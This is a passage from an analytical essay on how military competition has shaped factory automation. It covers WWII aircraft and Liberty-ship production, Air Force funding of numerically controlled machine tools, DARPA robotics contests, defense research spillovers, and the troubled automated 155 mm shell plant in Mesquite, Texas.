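The state can also help by being one of the first customers. The supplier Xianheng plans to help DEEP Robotics sell 100 robot dogs in 2026 for 900,000 to 1 million yuan each, according to Global Times' *China's robotics industry growth gains pace, helped with rapid tech advancement*. The robots are mainly for inspecting power grids, which in China belong to state-owned companies. The sales would be worth up to 100 million yuan, about a tenth of AgiBot's revenue in 2025. They would be recorded as ordinary sales rather than state support, even though a guaranteed order can be worth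 more to a young company than a research grant. However, if the robot dogs inspect the grid more cheaply than people do, the power companies would have a reason to buy them even without state encouragement.

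## What mobilization for the Second World War did to automation

The Second World War is the usual example of military competition transforming a country's factories, but it is a better precedent for mass hiring than for replacing workers with machines. US government purchases rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants. American factories installed a great deal of equipment and came to need far fewer hours of work per ship or plane. But the military wanted so many more ships and planes that the factories needed more workers too.

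### How the government took over the risk

Most U.S. mobilization came after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025) estimates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the country did barely 5% of its 1940–45 defense spending before the attack. It built over 300,000 aircraft in those years, only one in twelve of them before the attack. The armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to over 12 million in 1945, which took workers away just as factories needed them. By 1944, roughly 40% of manufacturing went into munitions.

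Few private investors would build a bomber plant that might have no customers in three years, so the government paid for many new plants and owned them. In 1941, government-owned plant and equipment equaled about 8% of what private manufacturers had. By 1944 it equaled 50%, so the government owned a third of the country's manufacturing capital.

The government also took on much of the risk of running the plants. Most aircraft contracts paid the company's audited costs plus a fixed fee for each plane, according to Ilzetzki. The payback rule matters little under such a contract, because a company that saves $120,000 in wages doesn't keep the money. Managers who had been told to deliver more planes and couldn't find enough workers still had a reason to want machines.

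Officials also controlled what factories could buy. Before Pearl Harbor they rationed almost nothing except machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and most other controls came later. The War Production Board coordinated military orders. The government froze wages at their March 1942 levels, and companies needed approval to raise them. Field describes an economy full of shortages, in which companies hoarded materials and production kept stopping and starting.

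### More planes from more people

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes, which some leading economists thought the country couldn't reach. The aircraft industry built about twice that many in 1944 alone.

Ilzetzki's totals for aircraft assembly plants show roughly how they increased production. The number of planes produced rose to about 3.5 times its January 1942 level, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose to about 2.5 times theirs. The average plane therefore took almost 30% less labor, and floor space per worker hardly changed.

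Planes were also getting bigger. Total factor productivity rose by about 35% if output is measured by the number of planes, but by roughly 250% if it is measured by their weight. More workers and larger buildings account for most of the growth in the number of planes, but for less than half of the growth in their total weight.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan became the best-known symbol of this production drive. The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart* describes how Ford divided the B-24 bomber into 11 major assemblies and then into 69 smaller ones. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that the plant assembled only 56 complete planes in 1942, partly because the government kept changing the design, while car-making methods work best when every product is the same. In April 1944, the plant finished 453 bombers in 468 working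 hours, or about one an hour, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

That is a measure of speed, not of how much labor Ford saved. A plant with enough workers can finish a bomber every hour even if each bomber takes many thousands of hours of work. Ford saved some labor, for example by replacing riveted parts with cast ones and pressing metal with hard steel dies, which lasted longer than soft ones. But line production was largely a way of organizing people. Before the war, skilled workers had built planes almost by hand. On a production line, interchangeable parts moved through a fixed sequence of operations, and each worker could learn a smaller job.

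Aircraft companies also sent work to small feeder plants in towns where they could still find workers. At the median aircraft plant, the share of hours worked in feeder plants rose from 10% to 30% during the war. This made it easier to use unskilled labor, though some executives complained that supervising the feeder plants was more trouble than it was worth.

Many of the new workers were women taking paid jobs for the first time. Field notes that employers valued women for assembling electronics and small parts, and for pulling cable through aircraft bodies, where being smaller helped. Women were absent almost twice as often as men, in part because childcare was scarce, and many plants began paying for it. At the median plant, absences rose from 5% of working hours at the beginning of 1943 to about 7% by the end of the year. Managers tried to reduce absences with nurses' visits, buses and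 prize draws for perfect attendance. They could do much less with machines, because machines of the time could not do most of the jobs.

The other main powers also looked for more workers first. Britain conscripted women for war work. Germany brought in millions of foreign workers, most of them by force, and the Soviet Union relied heavily on women and teenagers in the factories it had moved east.

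### Hours of work in a Liberty ship

Labor figures are better for the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, than for Willow Run. Sixteen American yards built 2,580 Liberty ships in four years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) uses government records to compare the four largest yards. The hours below are in thousands.

| Shipyard | First ship | Last ship | Yard record | Fall from first to last |
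|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735 | 475 | 406 | 73% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 | 70% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 465 | 412 | 61% |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 294 | 50% |

The Calship yard in Los Angeles took 273 days to build its first ship and 48 to build its last Liberty ship. The cost per ship fell much less than the labor, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million, presumably because the yard still had to pay for steel and engines.

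Economists long used these ships as a model case of learning by doing, in which people get better at a job by repeating it. An influential 1965 study found that each doubling of a yard's total production went with an 11 to 34% increase in output. Practice seemed the obvious explanation because the ships were supposedly identical and the number of ways (the berths where a yard builds its hulls) barely changed. But Thompson's records show that the yards had bought much more equipment and that the ships varied in quality.

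The first ships took so long partly because the yards weren't finished. Calship laid its first keel less than five months after construction of the yard began, before it had all its cranes and prefabrication buildings. Labor per ship fell by 45% over roughly the first twenty ships. Thompson assumes that this was entirely because the yard was being completed, but some of the improvement could have come from practice.

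Calship then kept adding equipment. Its shipways and the facilities first approved with them accounted for only a third of its eventual investment. Later money went to larger cranes, automatic welding machines, and buildings where workers could weld big sections of a ship on the ground before a crane lifted them into place. Welding is easier on the ground, and the machines could do some of it.

The timing connects these purchases directly to the war. On 16 January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, Calship got a contract for another 109 ships and the government approved $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding equipment. In June, after submarines had sunk more ships than expected, Calship got a contract for 60 more ships and, on the same day, $1.9 million for cranes and welding equipment. A peacetime shipping company would be unlikely to order on this scale, so the case that war sped up mechanization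 is strong here.

The machines' contribution is less certain. Thompson's 1997 draft estimates that new capital reduced labor per ship by about 70% and that a larger workforce raised it by about 30%, so learning explains almost none of the change. But equipment and experience increased so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. Thompson also corrects for errors in his capital figures by using the number of ships the yard had already built, which is the usual measure of experience, so his estimate for capital may include some learning. The published version, Thompson (2001), makes the more cautious claim that accounting for capital changes estimates of learning.

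The yards saved part of this time by building lower-quality ships. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 developed fractures, and in 19 of these the damage was serious enough to endanger or destroy the ship. Among ships begun before May 1943, Thompson estimates that the risk ranged from practically zero for those that took the most labor to almost a third for those that took the least. Automatic welding had weakened some joints. Some welders, who got bonuses for fast work, filled gaps with loose metal and welded over it. The agency responsible for inspections had told the yards that finishing ships early mattered more than full durability. Still, Thompson calculates that repairs and lost time at sea offset only a small part of the labor savings. Design changes in 1943 reduced the risk considerably.

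Data on a wider range of American military products suggest that experience lowered costs, but less than early shipyard studies implied. About half of the wartime fall in costs was associated with growing experience, and the other half followed a trend over time that did not depend on output. The effect of large military orders on production costs may therefore be overstated.

### What pressure did to aircraft plants

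The government tended to give orders to aircraft plants that were already productive, so a simple comparison of busy and quiet plants would be misleading. To get around this, Ilzetzki uses monthly data on 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and predicts demand for a particular bomber from the number of bombers that all the other plants were making at the time. He argues that military needs, rather than the efficiency of particular plants, determined the national mix of bombers, fighters and transport planes. For example, after the air force lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on the German town of Schweinfurt in August 1943, it wanted more fighters to escort its bombers.

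He finds that a 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, so the gain did not come only from more floor space per worker. At plants that already ran their equipment for unusually long hours, output per hour rose about 60% more than at other plants, and total factor productivity rose twice as much.

Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that already runs most of the day can't meet a big order just by adding a shift, so it has to find a better way of working. By the end of the war, nearly half of the plants had reported some use of mass-production techniques, and most plants that adopted many of these techniques were under heavy pressure. The count comes from newspapers and company reports, so it may overrepresent companies that were good at publicity.

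These results support the idea that military demand can make factories more productive, at least when they have little room to expand in other ways. They are weaker evidence about automation, because some of the new techniques required new machines but others involved better scheduling or a better arrangement of the same equipment. Ilzetzki also can't tell how long the gains lasted, because the detailed reports stopped after the war, though the plants that had been under pressure and built the most planes increased their patenting faster over the following decade.

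### How productivity could rise in plants and fall overall

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), Field argues that the war made American manufacturing less productive. Total factor productivity had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. He calculates that it then fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in total. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4% a year, or about 9% in total.

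According to Field, manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year between 1941 and 1948, while output per hour hardly grew. Together with his other figures, that capital growth implies that capital per hour of work rose by something like 40%, so factories didn't lack equipment. Some of the machinery could only make weapons that nobody ordered after 1945.

Field thinks the main reason was the sudden change in what factories made. Companies had to learn to build unfamiliar products, and soon after they became good at it, the war ended and they had to change again. Shortages made things worse. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* reports that Japan had cut off nearly all of the United States' natural rubber by April 1942.

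He uses two bombers to explain how productivity can seem to rise the whole time and still end up lower. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a B-24 takes 100 units of labor at first and 50 after a year of practice. The plant then closes briefly and reopens to make the larger B-29, which takes 300 units at first and 150 a year later. The plant improves in nearly every month. If one B-29 is worth three B-24s, the plant is as productive at the end of the second year as it was at the end of the first. If a B-29 is worth only two, the plant is a third less productive.

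Nobody knows how much output one plane should count for relative to the other, since neither had a market price outside the military. The B-29 cost about three times as much, but it could fly farther and carry more. During the war, government statisticians assumed that munitions prices stayed flat. Field acknowledges that his figures for individual war years are therefore uncertain. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable, because factories mostly made civilian goods in both years. Some economists remain unconvinced, including Robert Gordon, who studies American productivity.

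Most of the apparent conflict with Ilzetzki comes from differences in what each study measures. Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another, so his estimates would miss a shortage that slowed all of them equally. He also follows each aircraft model separately, which leaves out much of the productivity lost in switching between models. Moreover, aircraft companies kept making aircraft, while many other companies had to make products that were new to them. Productivity could therefore rise in aircraft plants while falling in manufacturing as a whole.

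The remaining disagreement is about whether the gains lasted. The patents are a reason to think that some aircraft companies learned things of lasting value. But Field's evidence is the better guide to the overall effect, because it covers all of manufacturing and extends beyond the war. It counts against the idea that total war put American industry permanently ahead of where commercial investment would have taken it. Field believes that productivity would have kept growing strongly without the war. At its earlier growth rate, productivity would have been about 24% higher in 1948 than in 1941, though it is generous to assume that rate would have lasted seven more years.

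### The jobs that government plants left behind

Some of the factories had lasting effects on the places around them. Garin and Rothbaum (2025), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, study plants that the government built outside major cities for security reasons. According to Equitable Growth's summary of the project, *Public Investment, Manufacturing Work Opportunity, and Upward Mobility in Midcentury America*, private companies would not have chosen these locations. This makes it easier to separate the plants' effects from growth that would have happened anyway.

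The government's wartime plants led to more high-wage manufacturing jobs in their counties for decades after the war. Men born before the war in counties that got a plant earned about $1,200 a year more as adults, in 2020 dollars, than men from similar counties without one. Garin and Rothbaum think these men earned more mainly because well-paid jobs were available nearby. The country as a whole may not have gained as many jobs as these counties did, since some companies might otherwise have expanded elsewhere.

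### What carries over to a rivalry without open war

The size of wartime demand is the hardest thing to reproduce. At their peak, aircraft purchases alone equaled 10% of prewar GDP. The Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous systems and drones equals about 0.2% of 2022 US GDP. An order of that size could still overwhelm a few specialized suppliers and push them to change how they work, as happened at the aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied, but it is unlikely to put much of manufacturing under the same pressure.

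Smaller military buildups may be a closer match for the present rivalry. Field cites a study that found manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after the increases in defense spending during the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Reagan years. This fits his explanation, since a sudden change in what the government buys forces factories to adjust even without a world war.

Government ownership would be easier to copy. A state can build an automated munitions plant in peacetime and keep it ready, whether or not a private owner could ever recover the cost. But Calship's experience suggests the state should expect to keep paying after the plant opens, because two thirds of the investment at Calship came after the first approvals.

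The biggest difference between the Second World War and today is what machines can do. A shipyard short of welders in 1942 could buy automatic welding equipment, but it still needed people to position the steel, fit the pipes and paint the hull. Robots can now do some of this work, so the same shortage might lead a company to buy more machines and hire fewer people. Governments short of soldiers would have another reason to encourage this.

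Modern robots might also reduce waste when orders change. A die made to press one part of a B-24 was close to worthless once the air force stopped buying B-24s, whereas a factory can reprogram a robot arm to make something else. But much of the cost of installing a robot goes to grippers, fixtures and engineering for a particular product, and a company that switched from shells to car parts would have to pay for much of that again.

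## From military research to civilian factories

The US Air Force paid for the development of the first reprogrammable machine tools. It wanted them for making aircraft parts, but many kinds of factories later used versions of them. Economists call it a spillover when one sector uses knowledge or equipment that another paid for. Little of the Pentagon's robotics money goes to factories, so its effect on industrial automation depends largely on spillovers.

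### How defense money reaches a factory

The simplest route is a research contract. The military pays a university or company to develop something that might not earn money for decades. Others learn from the publications, the patents or the machine itself, and the engineers take what they learned to their next employers.

The military can also buy a machine while it is still too expensive for anyone else, which gives the manufacturer income while it learns to build the machine more cheaply. A customer that buys thousands of machines can insist that they all run the same programs, which makes them more useful to other buyers.

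Military research can fail to benefit civilian factories. Secrecy may keep civilian companies from using it. A machine designed to make bomber parts may be more precise, and so more expensive, than a car factory needs. Engineers who work on missiles aren't available to civilian companies. Several of these problems came up in the history of numerical control.

### Parsons, the Air Force and MIT

Before the 1950s, a skilled machinist usually guided a lathe or milling machine by turning its wheels and levers. In numerical control (NC), an electronic unit moves the tool by following coded numbers, originally punched in paper tape. To make a different part, the operator changes the tape and sets up a new piece of metal.

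John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades, got the idea for an automatic cutting machine from making templates to check the blades. American Precision Museum's *John T. Parsons* describes how he and Frank Stulen made the templates in 1947 by calculating a series of cutter positions on an IBM machine and then setting each position by hand. The machine he had in mind would read the positions and do the cutting itself. When Parsons learned that Lockheed was planning an aircraft with pockets carved into its metal parts to save weight, he gave the Air Force a series of demonstrations and persuaded it to pay for the machine.

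GAO's *Numerically Controlled Industrial Equipment* dates the contract to 1948, while IEEE Computer Society's *John T. Parsons* dates it to 1949. Parsons hired IBM, the Snyder Corporation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as subcontractors. MIT had a laboratory for servomechanisms, which are motors that use feedback to reach a set position. The military had used them during the war to aim guns at targets found by radar.

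The Air Force made MIT the main contractor in 1951, according to Space Studies Institute's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), and in 1952 MIT demonstrated a milling machine that could move in three directions at once. Today's Machining World (2011) notes that the project became larger and more expensive at MIT, though Parsons still got the first patent.

MIT gave its results to any interested company for free in 1953, so secrecy was not a problem. Manufacturers showed commercial models in 1955, and several were in use by 1957, according to FIU's *CNC History*. That was eight or nine years after the first contract, and even then very few machines were in use.

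### Who bought the machines

In 1955 the Air Force began ordering 100 NC milling machines for $35 million, or $350,000 each. American factory workers earned about $4,000 a year at the time, so one machine would have had to replace more than 40 of them to pay for itself in two years. Few companies spending their own money would have bought one. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) finds that early use was mostly confined to aircraft companies, which got much of their revenue from government contracts that covered their costs.

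The table shows how slowly NC spread. The figures for 1972 and 1973 come from GAO. Boustan and colleagues estimated the shares of all tools, because nobody collected yearly data on which industries used the machines. They combined each industry's 1958 mix of tools with the growing share of computerized tools in exports from Japan, Germany and Italy.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 onward | NC machines ordered by the Air Force | 100 |
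| 1972 | NC share of US metalworking equipment shipments | 15% |
| 1973 | NC machines in use in US industry | about 21,000 |
| Early 1970s | Estimated share of tools in seven metal industries | under 5% |
| 1990 | Estimated share of tools in the aircraft industry, by value | up to 40% |
| 1990 | Estimated share of tools in the car industry, by value | 25% |

By 1973 the government owned only about 2,400 of the 21,000 machines, so most of the later growth came from private buyers, though many of them did government work. NC suited military production because its advantage is greatest on small batches. NC machines need fewer of the special devices that conventional machines often require to hold and guide each new part. In a manufacturer's example quoted by GAO, a batch of 20 parts took 21.7 hours on conventional machines and 5.7 hours with NC.

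Even so, the military was slow to use the technology it had paid for. GAO's investigators visited sites in each service and found that the sites usually considered NC only when an old machine wore out or new work was coming. The sites planned to buy a lot of equipment, but very little of it was NC.

The Pentagon also did little to create common standards. A factory needed a separate translation program for each combination of machine, control unit, programming language and computer. GAO thought the lack of standards might be holding NC back and wanted the Pentagon to take the lead. The Pentagon replied that it had pioneered NC to demonstrate its benefits, and that a program financed largely by industry would last longer.

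### Japan's cheaper controllers

Boustan and colleagues think the Air Force's goals and the scientists' own preferences made MIT's design extremely precise, versatile and expensive. American machines used closed-loop control, in which sensors measure where the cutting edge is so that the controller can correct errors. In the 1960s Japanese toolmakers, with help from the trade ministry, developed open-loop machines, which had no sensors to check whether the tool had moved as instructed. These weren't precise enough for aircraft, but they were much cheaper and good enough for many other products.

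In the mid-1970s microprocessors replaced much of the dedicated electronics, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC). Microprocessors also made it cheap to add the sensors for closed-loop control, so Japanese companies that had started with inexpensive machines could offer precise ones. American toolmakers switched to microprocessors later than their Japanese competitors.

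At the start of the 1980s the United States was still the world's largest producer of machine tools. By the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japanese and German firms, according to *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994). Boustan and colleagues put Japan ahead in computerized tools by the early 1970s, while the later date is for all machine tools.

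The Air Force does not deserve all the blame for this. Its contracts didn't stop American companies from also developing a cheap machine for ordinary workshops, and Japanese companies were quicker to build their machines from standard modules. But American toolmakers with military customers had less reason to look for cheaper designs.

How much sooner NC arrived because of the military is hard to say. The Air Force probably brought the invention forward by years, since no commercial buyer wanted a $350,000 milling machine. Wide use came only after microprocessors made the controls cheap. Intel designed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company, so a cheap version of NC might have appeared in the 1970s anyway. (Military and space programs had been the main buyers of early computer chips, though, so even the calculator owed something to the Cold War.)

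NC replaced human labor once it spread. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) found that industries more exposed to NC between 1970 and 2007 raised output per hour and cut production jobs.

### Noble's argument about control

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers chose NC over an equally promising method because that method left control with skilled workers, not because NC was better or cheaper.

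General Electric developed that method, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the movements, then the machine repeated them. With NC, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing. General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history, and according to notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, its managers saw the machinist's role in the recording as a defect.

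Noble thought military money let managers act on this preference. The Air Force created the market, so NC didn't have to compete on cost in its early years. According to the notes, the military spent $62 million on development alone. Noble's essay on machine design also cites Earl Lundgren, a sociologist who surveyed workshops in the late 1960s and saw planning and control move from the shop floor to the office. If Noble is right, the military affected who could correct a machine as well as how soon factories got one.

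The Air Force had a good technical reason to prefer NC that had nothing to do with strikes. Boustan and colleagues explain that the helicopter parts needed more precision than even skilled machinists could readily achieve, and a recording of a machinist's movements is unlikely to be more precise than the machinist. This argument is weaker for ordinary parts, which a machinist could make well.

A numerical control specialist objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument fails for the industry he chose, machine tools and the tool-and-die shops that supply it. Japan's experience also counts somewhat against Noble, because Japanese companies built numerical controllers for commercial customers without the influence of the American military or a strike at General Electric. But MIT's results had been freely available since 1953, so Japanese engineers weren't choosing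 between two equally developed methods.

Managers valued machines that needed less skill. GAO lists lower skill requirements among the advantages of NC, which suggests that companies would have wanted the machines even without military encouragement. Managers didn't get everything they hoped for. GAO also found plants using more highly skilled operators than the machines seemed to need, and Boustan and colleagues found that union members were largely protected from the job losses.

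Noble explains persuasively why managers liked NC and why its high cost mattered so little at first. His claim that record-playback was equally promising is much harder to assess, because nobody spent a comparable amount developing it.

### DARPA's cars and humanoids

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, later began offering prizes. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course of about 140 miles fastest. The best vehicle got a little over seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six finished a course with traffic in a mock city.

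Those contests led to driverless taxis mainly through the engineers who took part. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, which had won in 2005 and 2007, and started its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 16 years after the first contest. The lag is more than 30 years if counted from DARPA's earlier work on driverless vehicles in the 1980s.

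DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes, plus grants to some teams, while Google and its investors spent billions. The contests probably sped up the project by gathering the right people and showing that the problem was solvable. The military got less from the contests than it wanted. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the army fell far short.

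DARPA's Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015, after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, where robots could do little to help. The tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight tasks in the final, but many robots fell over. The winning Korean robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it had to walk less.

Humanoids reached paying customers about 12 years after the challenge began. In 2024 Agility Robotics, which grew out of a DARPA-funded university laboratory, put its robots to work moving boxes in a Georgia warehouse. Humanoids are still uncommon in factories, so the lag between research and wide use is still growing. DARPA may have helped start the field, but it didn't give American companies a lasting lead in making humanoids, most of which now come from China.

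### Does defense research increase private research?

All three cases were successes to some degree, and historians rarely write about the many military projects that came to nothing. Statistical studies avoid this bias by examining total spending, including spending on failed projects.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. Because governments may back industries that are already doing well, the paper predicts each industry's defense research spending by applying changes in the country's total defense research budget according to the industry's usual share. A war scare can raise that total even if no particular industry has become more promising.

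They find that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to roughly 5% more privately funded research. For example, if companies in an industry spend $100 million on research and the government spends $20 million, an extra $2 million from the government would lead companies to spend about $5 million more. This is evidence that government funding does not displace private research, at least within the industry that receives it. They also find productivity gains.

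The Second World War provides a second test, because the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded a huge amount of applied research. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses records of all the inventions the agency funded and finds that the money led to clusters of technology companies across the country. The effects on invention, new high-tech companies and jobs lasted until at least the 1970s. MIT was the agency's largest contractor, so the laboratory that later developed NC was part of this boom.

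Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less encouraging about defense. They searched the major postwar changes in research budgets at five US agencies for increases that economic conditions didn't explain, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each one, using data from 1948 to 2021.

An increase in civilian research that raised the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%, mostly after eight years or more. The study found little evidence that defense research produced any lasting gain within 15 years. Private research rose after an increase in defense research, as Moretti and colleagues would expect, but the rise later reversed.

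Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as one reason. Another is that defense money goes mostly to developing and improving products, while civilian money pays for more basic research, which has more uses. They also acknowledge that defense spillovers may take longer. NC is an example, since very few factories used it in 1964, 15 years after the Air Force contract. Their defense estimates are also very imprecise, so a substantial gain remains possible.

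NASA, which counts as civilian, received the largest part of the increases in civilian research money, and the United States went to the moon largely to beat the Soviet Union. Some of the high return that Fieldhouse and Mertens find for civilian research may therefore come from work that was motivated by great-power rivalry but was less secret and less tied to weapons than military research.

### Inventing a machine and using it widely

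The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more power from using an important technology throughout their economy than from inventing it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. These take decades to raise productivity because companies need ordinary engineers who can adapt them to thousands of different jobs.

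One of Ding's main examples is the rivalry between the United States and Germany before the First World War. Germany led in science and in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. Ding thinks this explains why the United States became the stronger economy. He relies on a few historical cases in which the countries also differed in size, resources and politics, so it is hard to be sure that diffusion was the cause.

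NC fits Ding's view fairly well at the level of one industry. The United States invented it, but Japan made it cheap and took much of the market. But Japan didn't overtake the American economy, which Ding attributes to American companies spreading computers through many more industries.

If Ding is right, a government that wants to keep up with a rival should focus less on prizes and prototypes and more on technicians, standards and cheap equipment. Rivalry would then speed up automation most when officials accept that advice. The Pentagon had a chance to follow some of it in 1974, when GAO asked it to standardize NC.

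### When the military buys from commerce

By the 1980s NC tools were moving from commercial to military use. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export controls. American officials said the Soviet navy used them to make quieter submarine propellers. The US Air Force had paid to develop the technology that these two companies, both from allied countries, supplied to its main rival.

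Military use of civilian technology has become more common as companies have taken over research. In the mid-1960s the US government paid for about two thirds of the country's research and development, whereas companies now pay for roughly three quarters. In 2015 the Pentagon set up an office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to buy commercial technology. Both armies in Ukraine have flown camera drones that the Chinese company DJI designed for civilian customers. Humanoid robots could also move from civilian to military use, since some Chinese manufacturers already have military ties.

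Military orders can still make a commercial machine cheaper by increasing production. But an army that buys an existing drone or robot does much less to speed up invention than the Air Force did in 1949, because the manufacturer had already developed the machine for other customers.

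## Munitions and weapons factories since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created sudden demand for 155 mm artillery shells, which hardly anyone except governments buys. American factories were making about 14,000 a month. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026) reports that Ukrainian gunners at one point fired about 8,000 a day, a rate that would use up a year of American production in three weeks. The US Army decided to raise output to 100,000 a month by October 2025 and paid for several highly automated plants. Companies would not have built these plants for profit alone, so they are a good test of how military pressure affects automation.

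### How a 155 mm shell is made

A shell is a hollow steel body filled with explosive. One plant makes the body and another fills it.

A shell's body starts as a steel bar, which a saw cuts into blocks. A furnace heats each block until it glows, and a press forges it into a hollow cylinder in several stages. At the Army's plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, a robot moves the hot steel from stage to stage, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton, PA*. Lathes cut the cylinder to size. Next, in a step called nosing, the plant reheats the tip to 1,500 degrees in 15 seconds and presses it into a point. CENTCOM's *Nosing Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant* (2024) gives a seam, wrinkle or crack in the nose as reason to reject the shell. Furnaces then harden the steel, and automatic spray guns paint it.

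Machines already do most of the cutting, pressing and painting, even in buildings more than a century old. The Scranton plant has over 120 lathes, some numerically controlled. It still needs many workers, and TIME found hundreds working around the clock to keep the machines running.

The finished body goes to a second plant, which pours in melted explosive, lets it set, adds the remaining parts and packs the shell for shipping. The Army calls this work loading, assembling and packing. Soldiers fit the fuze in the field. If the explosive shrinks away from the steel as it cools, the shell may be defective. A 1993 specification for an older shell required a new manufacturer to X-ray every shell in a test batch of about 2,500, according to a ruling by the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts.

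### The plant in Mesquite, Texas

By 2022 General Dynamics, one of the largest American arms companies, was the only US producer of 155 mm shell bodies. It ran the Scranton plant and had bought a small competitor in 2020. It could have built another plant like Scranton, but in the fall of 2022 it offered the Army a newer kind of plant. The proposal, described in ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), relied on Repkon, a Turkish company that had never had a Pentagon contract.

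Repkon's method, flow-forming, adds a step after forging in which a machine spins the steel and squeezes it outward. The same equipment could in principle make shells of several sizes. Repkon also had a production line ready to sell, while General Dynamics would have had to buy conventional machines one at a time. General Dynamics proposed one Repkon line, and the Army ordered three.

The Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility opened in May 2024. The U.S. Army promised that it would be highly automated and switch quickly between products from 60 to 155 mm (*Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility*, 2024). It valued the contracts at $576 million and said it would own the equipment and lease it back to General Dynamics. The state took on most of the risk, as it had with the government-owned plants of the Second World War.

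The three lines were supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The Department of War Office of Inspector General reported in *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026) that, as of March, the plant had not made a single body that met the contract's specifications. The inspector general put the cost to the Army at $469 million. The Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million.

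Former workers told ProPublica that oil-soaked robot arms caught fire while handling steel at 1,800 degrees. Other arms swung into machine tools and broke their windows, and automated carts got lost. The flow-forming machines often cracked the steel, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. So few shells got through that many workers had nothing to do, and managers took away their chairs after finding some of them asleep. General Dynamics says the article misrepresents what happened, but it did not answer when ProPublica asked which statements were wrong.

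In August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop on two of the plant's three lines, according to ProPublica. White says the order covered the whole plant. The Army lifted the order in April 2026.

### Why the line failed

Repkon's production line was built for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses a different steel. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that officials accepted "an unproven production process because equipment was already available." They expected adapting the existing line to be faster than ordering a new one. The public version of the report omits the specific technical problems, so outsiders can't tell which machine contributed most to the failure.

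The Army also gave General Dynamics the work without competing bids, by adding it to the company's existing contract for Scranton. Congress had loosened the rules for contracts related to Ukraine, which let work begin before the two sides had settled the terms. Officials at Scranton told the inspector general that they already had trouble with the company's maintenance and punctuality. Army Contracting Command replied that nobody had raised such concerns with it and that its superiors had approved the plan. Another bidder would have had reason to point out that Repkon had never made the M795, though competition might not have produced a better plant.

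The Army took this risk because it was in a hurry. It never saw a full Repkon line in operation, because Repkon said its customers wanted privacy. The Army also didn't make General Dynamics show that the equipment could produce the newer shell. It told ProPublica that formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was in place. That may be true of a complete line, but it doesn't explain why the Army ordered three at once. If the lines cost about the same, starting with one would have put roughly $156 million at risk instead of $469 million.

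Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that General Dynamics missed milestones within seven months and that the Army sent its first letter about the schedule in June 2023, almost a year before the opening ceremony.

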